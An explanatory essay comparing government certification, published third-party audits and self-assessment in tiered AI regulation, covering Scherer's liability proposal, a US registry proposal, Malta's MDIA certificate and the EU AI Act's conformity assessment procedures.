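# Government certification and published third-party audits in tiered AI regulation

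## Certification, audit and self-assessment: the terms and the tiered design

A tiered AI regime is a set of rules that subjects some artificial intelligence systems to stricter checks than others. A risk tier is the legal category that determines how strict the check is. In one such design, the developer of a high-risk system needs a certificate from a government authority before anyone may sell or use the system. The authority bases its decision on the work of an outside auditor, which must be accredited, meaning officially recognized as competent and independent. The developer of a low-risk system needs no approval but must let an independent auditor examine the system, and the auditor's report or a summary of it must be public.

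*AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body, explains that European Union law imposes only transparency duties on operators of systems with little or no risk. The outside audit in the low-risk half of the tiered design would therefore be a new burden for the makers of most such systems, even though it could not block a product.

### Who gathers the evidence and who signs

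The vocabulary comes from product regulation. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that a product, process, system, person or body meets specified requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, breaks this into steps. Someone gathers evidence by testing, inspecting or auditing. Someone then reviews the evidence, decides whether it shows that the requirements are met, and issues a formal statement, which the standard calls an attestation. Repeat checks, or "surveillance", keep the statement valid.

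An audit belongs to the evidence-gathering step. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An audit is third-party if the auditor is independent of both the developer and the user of the system. A published audit more or less ends at the evidence-gathering step, with the findings released to the public and no official approving or rejecting anything.

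Certification comes later in the sequence, with the decision and the statement. In the ISO sense, any independent body can certify, and private companies often do. Government certification is narrower because a public authority makes the decision, and the system cannot go on the market until that authority approves it. The EU's "notified bodies" fall somewhere between the two. A member state designates these organisations, which are usually private, to assess products, but does not rule on each product itself. Where the law requires a notified body, that body both examines the product and issues the certificate.

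In a self-assessment, the developer does all of this itself. It may pay an outside laboratory for tests, but it signs the statement itself, in what the standard calls a supplier's declaration of conformity. According to Carnahan and Phelps, such declarations are generally for cases where failure would do little harm, penalties are adequate, or somebody can get bad products off the market. Nobody has better access to a system than its developer, but Brundage and colleagues point to commercial pressure on internal safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Outsiders are often free of that pressure but see too little of the system to judge its risks.

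### Approving an auditor is not approving a system

Accreditation is also an attestation, but it covers the auditor, not the AI systems the auditor will later assess. An accreditation body examines whether the auditor is competent, impartial and consistent. Hiring an accredited auditor therefore shows nothing about the developer's own product.

Some certificates add to the confusion because they cover a company's procedures. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the way an organisation runs and monitors its AI work, and a company can be certified under it without anyone certifying a particular model. Kuch and Kirmes argue that for complex systems such as deep neural networks, researchers have not settled how much bias in a dataset is acceptable or when a model counts as robust, so assessors have to rely on indirect evidence from management and monitoring.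 They call management-system certificates the only trust anchor available for such models. If they are right, the certificates should also be treated with caution, because a company with good procedures can still produce a bad model.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, specifies who may audit and certify these management systems. It covers the auditor's impartiality, but *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) criticises it for not covering the evidence behind the auditor's conclusions. Two equally impartial auditors could therefore issue certificates after very different amounts of scrutiny.

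The criteria limit what any of these checks can show. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers only the safety of the cord, and so gives no assurance about the heating element. Similarly, an audit of a hiring tool for racial bias does not show whether the tool treats older applicants fairly or identifies suitable people well.

### Six questions for describing a scheme

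Since "audit" and "certificate" can each stand for quite different arrangements, it helps to put the same six questions to every scheme:

- Who examines the system?
- Who decides whether it passes?
- Who pays for the check?
- What does the public get to read?
- When does the check happen again?
- What follows from failure?

The same body may both examine and decide, as a notified body does, or different bodies may do each, as in the design with a government certificate. An auditor who depends on a client for fees has a reason to please that client. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) identifies significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund.

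Publication can mean anything from a full report to a line in a register. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a summary or a redacted version, and giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. They reason that some safety and security details are legitimately confidential. A redacted report is still a published audit, but readers have to take more of it on trust.

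Repeat assessments are harder to arrange for AI than for a product such as a coffee pot, because developers keep changing their systems after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want major changes and serious incidents to trigger new reviews in addition to the periodic ones. EU law has a related concept, "substantial modification", which depends partly on whether the provider foresaw or planned the change in its initial conformity assessment, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page. A developer can therefore have some updates assessed in advance.

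The consequences of failure range from bad publicity to a ban on sale. A scheme that is strict on the other five questions can still have little effect if a developer faces no consequences when its system fails.

### One hiring tool under three kinds of check

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs, scores the applicants and passes the best-scoring ones to a recruiter. The EU's AI Act treats this use as high-risk because its list of high-risk employment uses includes filtering job applications, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes covers CV screening. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, writes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even if a human, such as the recruiter here, makes it.

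**Self-assessment.** The Act prescribes a procedure based on internal control for hiring tools, even though they are high-risk. This procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (an outside examiner), according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* page. The company verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and checks its design and development process, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. These duties were postponed and now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* page.

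The company may learn a lot from this exercise, including unwelcome things, such as that the tool marks down people who took time off to raise children. The employer who buys the tool learns that the company has declared it compliant. Applicants learn little or nothing about how the tool did in tests. Before launch, only the company can hold the tool back. Once it is on sale, an employer can stop using it, and a regulator with the necessary power can order it off the market, but the regulator first has to discover that something is wrong.

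**Published audit.** An independent auditor runs the tool on a set of applications and publishes results such as how often it puts forward candidates of each race and sex. New York City already requires a similar bias audit to be published every year. In *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, Buckley, Byrne and colleagues (2023) illustrate what people could learn by comparing such figures in a public register. They invent two hiring systems and list how strongly each input, such as race or postcode, influences the result. The figures suggest that one system discriminates by race directly, while the other does so by using the applicant's postcode as a proxy. An employer choosing between the systems could learn this from the register, whereas the vendors would be unlikely to advertise it.

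An auditor may need more than the published figures. Buckley and colleagues say an external auditor would have to observe how the developer trained the model to confirm that a system discriminates through proxies. Buyers and applicants do not have that access.

However, nobody gains a new power to stop the tool. The company can publish a poor result and keep selling, unless another law, such as a ban on discrimination, prevents it. Buckley and colleagues expect much of the pressure to improve to come from the market, and they cite car safety ratings. Carmakers brought anti-lock brakes to the rating programmes to be measured, cars with the brakes scored better, and regulators eventually made them compulsory. The comparison is only partly convincing for hiring. People choose their own cars and want good brakes, whereas job applicants do not choose the software that screens them. The pressure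 would have to come from employers, who may care more about processing applications quickly.

**Government certification.** The company opens its system and records to an accredited auditor, the auditor reports to a public authority, and the authority decides whether to certify the system. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes Malta's state certificate for technology, which follows this order. The authority sees more than it would under either of the other checks, and it can stop the tool before any applicant encounters it. If the law also lets the authority withdraw the certificate, it can stop the tool later.

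The employer and the applicant may learn only that the tool passed. Unless the law also requires publication of the auditor's findings, the public could know less about a certified high-risk tool than about a low-risk one with a published audit. A government that adopts the tiered design therefore has to decide explicitly whether to require publication for certified tools.

### Three ways of drawing the tiers

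The AI Act sorts systems mainly by intended use, so the same software can be high-risk in a recruitment office and low-risk elsewhere. The intended use is the one the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of the authorities.

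Tiers can also be based on capability. The US agency NTIA, in *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), endorsed tiers that reflect both a system's risks and its capabilities, and reported that some commenters suggested highly capable models might need certification before release. Brundage and colleagues define "frontier" AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. They prefer this to a threshold of computing power or spending because capabilities bear more directly on risk. However, a model can drop out of this category without changing, because competitors have released better ones.

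Lawmakers also consider a company's size. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, amends the AI Act and provides for extending some of its relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones, because they face similar administrative burdens. Size is a better guide to what a firm can afford than to how its product can affect people, since a small firm's hiring tool may screen a very large number of applicants.

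A single general-purpose model can fall under all of these headings at once. If a large developer releases one of the most capable models in the world and a start-up builds the CV-screening tool on it, the model is in the top tier by capability, the tool is high-risk by use, and the start-up may qualify for lighter duties by size. Another customer might use the same model to tidy up meeting notes, which would ordinarily be low-risk.

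The developer may not be able to leave the high-risk tier to its customers. Under the European Commission's non-binding draft, a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and notes that many providers openly advertise their models for recruitment. The start-up cannot rely wholly on its own check either. Brundage and colleagues consider an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

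## Early proposals and Malta's state certificate

Proposals for a state certificate for AI go back at least to 2016. They differ most on what a developer should gain from holding a certificate or lose by going without one. Malta built a working scheme, and its history gives some evidence of how much these incentives matter.

### Lighter liability for certified systems

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the American lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, under which a new agency would certify AI systems as safe. Certification would change the developer's liability for any harm the system caused, but the agency could not ban uncertified systems.

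Anyone who sold an uncertified system would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm it caused even if nobody had been careless. Liability would be "joint and several", so a victim could collect the whole sum from the designer, the manufacturer or the seller. If the system had a certificate, the victim would have to prove negligence.

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a tool that has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of damage, however carefully the company builds it. Without a certificate, the company would pay an average of $100,000 a year in damages. With one, a careful company could expect to pay very little, so it should be willing to spend up to about $100,000 a year on certification. The maker of a chess program has almost no liability to avoid and would probably not apply. Developers would more or less sort themselves by risk, without a legislature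 having to list high-risk uses.

The incentive weakens when a company cannot pay. If the company in the example owns only $1 million and has no insurance, its expected bill drops to $10,000 a year, and so does the value of the certificate. Joint liability helps if there is a richer seller to sue. *AI Certification: Advancing Ethical Practice by Reducing Information Asymmetries* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) raises two further problems with relying on liability: the first harm from a high-risk system could be catastrophic, and developers cannot easily predict what courts will decide. Victims also have to know they were harmed before they can sue, and an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects will rarely find out.

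Scherer's agency would review the evidence and decide whether to certify a system. A developer that was refused certification could still sell its system at its own risk. The liability rule does not by itself determine who pays for the review, what the public can read, or when the agency reviews the system again.

### A public registry with occasional outside audits

Grabowicz, Perello and Zick (2023) also proposed a new US federal office, but they relied more on publicity than on liability. They sent their white paper, *Towards an AI Accountability Policy*, to NTIA in response to its request for comments. The new office would sort uses of AI by risk level, much as US regulators sort medical devices, and a public registry would let people compare competing systems.

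Grabowicz and colleagues worried that developers unavoidably inflate test scores. OpenAI had reported excellent exam results for GPT-4, and critics later argued that some of the test material had been in the training data. The group therefore wanted a barrier between developers and evaluators, so that systems would be tested on new questions. They took the idea from SAIL-ON, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA.

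The 2025 revision describes the checks in more detail. The developer carries out an internal audit and puts the results on an "AI card" in the registry. The card gives the system's performance and shows how strongly each input, such as a postcode, affects its decisions. The agency then runs an automated audit, in which its server sends test cases to the developer's system and receives the answers. The agency doesn't need access to the code. A system can earn certificates for specific claims, for example that 93% of the scientific references a language model gives are accurate.

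External audits cover the whole life of a system, including its training, and cost much more. Under the proposal, they would be infrequent, with rules for each sector on when they happen. Developers of high-risk systems might have to keep their code, data, model parameters and training random seeds so that an auditor can reproduce each step. The full findings would stay confidential, and the registry would carry a summary.

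The external audit also helps detect cheating. Automated tests cannot stay secret for long, since every question has to reach the developer's system. The revision therefore splits the test data into two similar halves. One half is public and used for routine checks. The agency keeps the other half secret for external audits and does not let a system communicate with the outside world after it has received those questions. If a system does much better on the public half, its developer may have trained on those questions, perhaps by accident, and the agency should investigate.

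The 2023 version proposes full registration, description and auditing only for systems in high-risk areas. The 2025 version would require every commercial system to be registered, with its risk level determining any further duties. It also proposes a separate entry for each deployment, down to a particular shop, because a system approved for one purpose may end up being used for another. A later version replaces the single US office with an open standard that would let offices in different countries exchange information while setting their own requirements. The two invented hiring systems described earlier come from that version.

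The authors still object to mandatory licensing. They argue that requiring a licence to develop AI would mainly hold back smaller developers and so frustrate the development of trustworthy AI. This is plausible, since a large company can spread the cost of a licence over more sales. However, the 2025 version also says that general-purpose generative models that might be used in consequential decisions would need "registration and approval for marketing". A start-up could build such a model freely but would still need permission to sell it, which is close to what a government certificate for high-risk systems involves. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against licensing developers than against certifying products.

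Under this design, developers assess their own systems and connect them to the agency's server, and the agency runs the tests. Someone also has to collect the test data, which the paper acknowledges is slow and expensive. The main penalty for a poor result is that buyers can see it. The paper presents the registry as a way to encourage good designs rather than punish bad ones, and predicts that the tests will change as the technology does.

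### The White Paper's two programmes

The European Commission published a White Paper on AI in 2020, before the EU had any AI law. Cihon and colleagues read it as proposing two separate certification programmes that would use similar criteria, such as the Commission's ethics guidelines.

They think the Commission meant voluntary self-certification for low-risk applications. Developers would have a reason to take part if customers preferred certified products, and would face penalties afterwards for false declarations. The White Paper also mentions enforcement before a product reaches the market, which they concede makes it ambiguous. They still favour self-certification because the two EU precedents the White Paper cites, CE marking and the Cybersecurity Act, both allow it for low-risk products.

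High-risk applications would need an outside assessment before sale, and the Commission planned to use the notified bodies that already assess other products. Cihon and colleagues warned that these bodies lacked expertise and capacity in AI, so a developer might obtain a certificate that meant little.

This was stricter in one respect than the later AI Act, which lets the makers of hiring tools assess themselves. It was looser than the tiered design for low-risk systems, which nobody outside the company would have examined. Cihon and colleagues rate self-certification as easy to run but poor at ensuring that certified systems meet the criteria, because the developer has a conflict of interest. They rate outside certification of AI systems as medium on the same question in their text, but high in their summary table. They recommend repeated assessments, and assessors who gather their own evidence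 instead of relying on the applicant's documents. They note that outside assessment raises questions about cost. They also see a risk of moral hazard in a planned Danish label for IT security and data ethics, because a single organisation funded by certification fees would set the criteria, review the applications and carry out the audits.

In 2018 Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, made a proposal closer to the low-risk half of the tiered design. He suggested a voluntary "Turing Certification" for low-risk AI systems and the companies that make them. Outside auditors would check the company, its development process and the finished product, and governments and consumers could favour certified suppliers. As of 2021, Australia had not adopted the scheme or settled the standards the auditors would apply.

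### How Malta's certificate works

Malta's *Innovative Technology Services and Arrangements Act* (2018) provides for recognised systems auditors, and a companion law created the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA). The authority began with blockchain systems and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements automatically, and published guidelines for certifying AI systems in 2019.

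The most detailed account is *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Its authors include MDIA's chairperson, Joshua Ellul, its first chief executive and its chief regulatory officer, which makes it a good source on how the scheme was meant to run and a weaker one on whether it was a good idea. To qualify, a system's logic has to rest on underlying datasets, and the system also has to show at least one typical feature of AI, such as predicting results for inputs it has not met before. The procedure then goes as follows:

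1. The developer sends MDIA an application with a "blueprint", which describes what the system does, how it works, where its limits lie and how the developer deals with risks such as biased data.
2. MDIA reviews the documents, carries out due diligence on the applicant and issues a letter of intent.
3. The developer appoints an approved systems auditor, and MDIA verifies that this auditor has the right skills for the job.
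4. The auditor examines the system and the way the developer runs it, and sends a report to MDIA.
5. MDIA reviews the report and decides whether to issue the certificate.

The auditor must be independent of the system and its operator, but according to MDIA's *Recognitions* page, the developer may choose any registered auditor. Auditors therefore still have a commercial reason to be lenient. MDIA makes the final decision, which limits the damage from a lenient report, but it relies on that report for much of what it knows about the system.

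Auditors mainly review the code to see whether it does what the blueprint describes. This suits a smart contract, where the code determines the behaviour, but works less well for a trained model. Ellul and colleagues acknowledge that bug-free software can still behave wrongly because of its training data, and that for many techniques nobody can tell exactly what the system has learnt. The AI version therefore adds 63 controls on matters such as fairness and human autonomy. The developer has to justify leaving out any that do not apply.

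It also adds requirements for the period after launch. A "harness" monitors inputs and outputs and reacts when they fall outside limits set in the blueprint. A "forensic node" records inputs, outputs and any data that helps explain the result. Cihon and colleagues add that this record must be physically stored within Maltese jurisdiction. The developer must also appoint a "technical administrator" who can intervene when MDIA, another authority or the law requires it, for instance by halting the system and reverting to an older model.

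For the CV-screening tool, the harness would catch a score of 140 out of 100. It would probably miss a tool that gave women slightly lower scores than equally qualified men, because each score would look normal. An auditor who thought to look for that pattern could find it only later, in the forensic node's records, and the administrator could then restore an earlier version.

The first audit, called Type 1, mainly checks whether the system works correctly. A Type 2 audit uses data from live operation to check that the earlier assurances still hold. Developers must renew the certificate every two years, and any material change to the system triggers a further audit. The definition of a material change is therefore important, since an audit can go out of date long before the two years are up.

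The auditor's report goes to MDIA, while users get plain-English disclosures covering the system's functions, its expected accuracy and the limits of what the developer has done to prevent bias. The English description has legal force and prevails if a certified system later behaves differently. Users can therefore hold the developer to that description, which they could not normally do with a published audit.

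### Voluntary unless another regulator requires it

Malta did not require anyone to get the certificate simply because their product used AI. Ellul and colleagues defend this choice mainly by arguing that the law should regulate activities, not technologies. An insurer should not discriminate, whether the decision comes from a neural network, a spreadsheet or a clerk, but a system that learns a household's sleeping patterns to save energy hardly needs a bias audit. They also doubt that anyone can define "AI" precisely, so they reject Scherer's proposal for an authority that regulates only AI. They think it would either miss similar software or end up regulating all of it.

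Other regulators could make the audit compulsory in their own fields, and two did. Malta's financial regulator required MDIA audits for cryptocurrency businesses. *BDO Malta granted Systems Auditor licence by the MDIA* (The Malta Independent, 2019) reports that the requirement applied to issuers and service providers applying for a licence under the Virtual Financial Assets Act. The health authority required an audit of the national COVID-19 tracing app. MDIA also consulted on an "enhanced" audit, which, according to the advisory firm CSB Group, would be compulsory for safety-critical systems and in fields where the relevant authority wanted extra security.

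The arrangement is practical for a small country because one technical authority can serve several regulators that could not each hire AI specialists. Its weakness is that someone other than the technical authority has to decide that a check is necessary. Ellul and colleagues give the example of recommendation systems on large social media platforms, which may look harmless but still affect society a great deal. They say they have no answer as to who should order an audit of such systems.

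### What became of the scheme

Malta had auditors in place before it launched the AI certificate. BDO's Maltese subsidiary became one of the first in May 2019, and MDIA later announced a fifth, Fact Technologies. The certificate launched in summer 2020, according to Cihon and colleagues, who reported in May 2021 that no one had yet applied for it. There appears to be no public total of certificates issued for either AI or blockchain.

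An empty list after less than a year, during a pandemic, is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the incentives. A Maltese developer that applied had to write a blueprint, hire an auditor, build the harness and the forensic node, and keep an administrator in place, all for a mark of trust that few customers had heard of. MDIA expected government buyers, businesses and consumers to create the demand, but certification brought no reduction in liability of the kind Scherer had proposed. The audits known to have been needed in Malta were ordered by another regulator.

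In December 2023, MDIA issued guidelines for a *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* (TARF). MDIA's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025 confirms that TARF has replaced the voluntary certification of blockchain systems and smart contracts. The framework also covers AI, cloud computing and connected devices. The Maltese government's page *The Technology Assessment Recognition Framework (TARF)* lists its four levels as self-assessment, a technology sandbox (a supervised setting for testing new products), a technology review and technology assurance. According to MDIA, self-assessment earns an acknowledgment, the two middle levels earn a "mark of credit" and only the top level leads to a certificate.

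Applicants choose what they want to be assessed against, so this works differently from the tiered regime it resembles. A company with a dangerous product can stop at self-assessment unless a regulator asks for more, while a cautious company can take a harmless product to the highest level. The levels show how closely someone has examined a system, not how much harm it could do.

MDIA's sandbox was still small in 2025, with ten applications active during the year. Three participants left after completing their programmes. The authority had 44 employees, over a third more than the year before, and certification was by then a minor part of its work. Malta had made it the country's lead authority under the EU's AI Act, responsible for supervising most AI systems on the market and for officially designating the outside bodies that assess them. Camilleri Clarke's *Malta at the forefront of technology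 certification* had earlier quoted MDIA's chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, as saying that certification was not mandatory but that EU policy might change this.

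## The European Union's AI Act

Unlike Malta's optional scheme, the EU's AI Act makes assessment compulsory. Once its high-risk rules take effect, a developer must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system or putting it to use, but for most kinds of high-risk system the developer carries out the assessment itself. An outside body usually must take part only if the system belongs to a product that already needs outside approval, such as a medical device, or if it works with biometric data such as faces and voices.

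*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the consolidated text of the amended Act.

### Two ways of becoming high-risk

Article 6 covers two groups of systems. The first is AI in products regulated by the existing EU laws listed in Annex I. Such a system is high-risk if it is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment. For example, software that looks for tumours in scans can itself be a medical device, while software that stops a lift's doors from closing on someone would be a safety component.

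The omnibus narrowed this group. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The group would normally exclude a program that sends lifts to the busiest floors, as well as AI in a product that needs an outside assessment only because of radio interference that doesn't affect health.

The Act's detailed requirements apply directly only to the products in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices, toys and lifts. For those in Section B, such as aircraft and cars, the EU writes comparable requirements into each sector's rules. The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and AI requirements for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028.

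The other group consists of sensitive uses, which Annex III lists under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including benefits, credit scoring and emergency calls), law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The Act calls the company that markets a system under its own name the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

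A provider can still avoid the high-risk category if its system poses no significant risk. The Act allows this for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already finished, look for departures from past decisions, or do preparatory work for someone else's assessment. Software that converts CVs to a standard layout might qualify, but the CV-scoring tool almost certainly would not, because scoring applicants from their personal data is a form of profiling, and systems that profile people always stay high-risk.

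The provider makes this judgement itself and needs nobody's approval. It has to write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database, and an authority can ask for the assessment later.

### Which assessment applies

Article 43 matches each kind of high-risk system to a procedure:

| Type of system | Procedure | Does an outside body take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
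| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied official standards | Provider chooses internal control or a notified body | Only if the provider wants it |
| Other biometric systems | Notified body (Annex VII) | Yes |
| Products in Annex I, Section A | The product law's own procedure, with the AI requirements added | Usually |
| Products in Annex I, Section B | The sector's own rules | Depends on the sector |

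Providers assess their own systems under seven of the eight headings in Annex III. These headings cover software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a university place or asylum, and software that helps the police judge whether evidence is reliable. A provider may hire an outside auditor, but the Act gives the auditor no part in the procedure.

Biometrics is the exception. This category includes systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions, but not systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. A provider of a covered system must go to a notified body if the relevant standards do not exist, if it has not applied them in full, or if the Commission has published them with a restriction, in which case the notified body checks the restricted part. Where standards are lacking,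 the Commission can issue its own technical rules, called "common specifications". A provider that follows these can choose between self-assessment and a notified body, as can one that follows a standard.

Some product laws require an outside assessment but let manufacturers avoid it by following harmonised standards. The omnibus clarified that adding a high-risk AI component does not remove this option, but manufacturers can use it only if they have also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. If a product falls under both Section A and Annex III, the product law's procedure applies.

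### Internal control

A high-risk system has to meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Under internal control, the provider itself checks its quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI) and its technical documentation. It also checks that its development process and its monitoring of the system after sale match that documentation.

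The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years and show to authorities on request. By signing, it takes responsibility for compliance. It also puts the CE marking on the system or its documents.

The documentation must contain much of what an auditor would want to see, including where the training data came from, how accurate the system is for particular groups, how the provider tested for discriminatory effects, and signed and dated test reports. A company that follows the rules honestly would be unlikely to miss that its hiring tool marks down older applicants.

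But Annex VI does not require new tests. If the company used a flattering set of test applications, the three checks do not require it to try a harder one. The same people may also write and review the documentation.

A start-up that builds a CV tool on another company's general-purpose model cannot describe the model's training data unless the supplier helps. The Act therefore requires such providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access, and the omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty.

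### Assessment by a notified body

The notified body procedure covers the same requirements, but somebody else has to be satisfied that the system meets them:

1. The provider chooses a notified body, sends it the documents on its quality management system, and declares that it has not made the same application elsewhere.
2. The body assesses the quality management system and gives a reasoned decision.
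3. The provider applies separately for an assessment of the AI system's technical documentation.
4. The body examines the documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, and it can require more evidence or more tests.
5. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it runs its own.
6. The body issues a certificate or refuses one, with reasons.

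Under the rules reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VII* page, the notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. If a system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. After certification, the body periodically audits the provider to make sure it maintains its quality management system.

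Assessment by a notified body is a much stronger check than internal control, mainly because the body can test the system and see the data. But the assessment still begins with documents the provider has written, and the body gets direct access to the model only as a last resort. The documentation for a large neural network may explain little about why the system behaves as it does, so this order could leave the assessor without the most useful evidence.

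A certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for AI in products, and the provider can have it renewed after a reassessment. The notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not fix the problem in time. Providers can appeal the decision.

Providers choose their notified body, so notified bodies have the same commercial reason to be lenient as Malta's auditors. The Act partly guards against this by requiring a notified body to report refusals and withdrawals to its national authority and the other notified bodies, though not to the public. This makes it harder for a rejected provider to apply to another notified body unnoticed.

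### When a public authority takes the notified body's place

If the police, an immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution is going to use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority for that field must act as the notified body instead of a private company. In member states this will often be the national data protection authority, and for EU institutions it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

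This rule comes close to the government certificate in the tiered design, since a public body decides whether the system may go into use. It goes further in that the authority also examines the system itself. But the rule only changes who does the assessment under the Annex VII procedure. A provider that has applied the standards in full can still choose internal control instead, even if its customer is the police.

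The omnibus also gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can take the work back immediately if the body does it badly. The provider pays the notified body directly.

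This arrangement divides the work between a private examiner and a responsible public authority, much as the tiered design does. It will probably cover few systems, because most high-risk uses need no outside assessment and national authorities generally remain responsible for AI in regulated products. A likely case is a company that sells an emotion-recognition service based on a general-purpose model it trained itself.

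### How a company becomes a notified body

A company that wants to assess AI systems applies to the "notifying authority" of its member state. It must show that it is independent of the providers it will assess and of their competitors, has permanent access to enough staff who understand the relevant AI and data, and has suitable liability insurance. It may not design or market high-risk AI, or sell consultancy that would conflict with its assessments.

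Accreditation helps but is not compulsory, as an applicant can submit other evidence of its competence. The notifying authority then informs the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it is not. If anyone objects, the Commission decides.

A designation covers only certain types of AI. The omnibus added a list of codes to identify these types, with separate codes for systems that process text, images, audio or structured data, one for generative AI, and one for emerging technologies, including AI agents. In principle, this should stop a body with expertise only in X-ray images from certifying a chatbot. But the codes don't indicate how good the assessors are, and the emerging technologies code is broad enough to cover systems with little in common.

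The national authority monitors the bodies it has designated and can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation. The Commission can step in if the member state does not act. When a body loses its designation, the authority must identify any certificates the body should not have issued and have them suspended or withdrawn. Other certificates can stay valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. This prevents sudden disruption for customers, but it also allows systems to stay on sale for months based on assessments by a body that has lost its designation.

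### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are general. Training data has to be suitable and a system has to be accurate enough for its purpose, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for either. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. European standardisation organisations write them at the Commission's request, and the standards take legal effect when the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal.

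A provider that follows such a standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must start by assuming that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. If a standard covers data quality but not human oversight, the provider must still show in some other way that its oversight is adequate.

Until a complete set of standards is available, every provider of a covered biometric system must have it assessed by a notified body. After that, providers that follow the standards can assess themselves. Better standards could therefore lead to fewer outside assessments. That is defensible if a standard is so precise that two competent people would reach the same result, but much less so if it requires "appropriate" measures and the provider decides what is appropriate.

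### What the public can look up

Before launch, the provider of an Annex III system must register it in an EU database. The entry states the system's purpose, briefly describes the data it uses and how it works, and includes the declaration of conformity, any certificate and the instructions for use. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The public may therefore find some performance figures, but they are the provider's own, and the underlying technical documentation stays confidential.

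The public database of high-risk systems has large gaps. Systems for policing, migration and border control are listed in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and critical infrastructure systems are listed in national registers. Private employers, unlike public authorities, do not have to register their use of a high-risk system, so a jobseeker cannot look up which companies use a particular CV tool. An employer must still tell applicants that it is using one.

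The database also lists systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Under the omnibus, providers still have to register these systems and name the exemption they rely on, but they no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons. Outsiders now have less information for judging whether a company has misclassified its product, although an authority can still ask for the full assessment.

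### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A system that has already been assessed needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This applies whether the provider sells the changed system to new customers or only updates it for existing ones.

If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider described in advance in its technical documentation do not count as substantial. For example, the hiring company could document that it will retrain its tool every month on new applications and explain how it will keep accuracy and bias within stated limits. Those updates would not trigger a new assessment. If the company then began selling the tool to help employers decide whom to promote, the intended purpose would have changed and the tool would need a new assessment.

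Replacing the general-purpose model underneath the tool is a harder case. The new model may score better on average but treat some group worse, so a company that had not planned for the switch would need to check whether it affects compliance. Under internal control, the company itself decides whether the change is substantial. A provider with a notified body has to tell that body about relevant changes, so the body has a chance to disagree with the provider's assessment.

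### The law in December 2026

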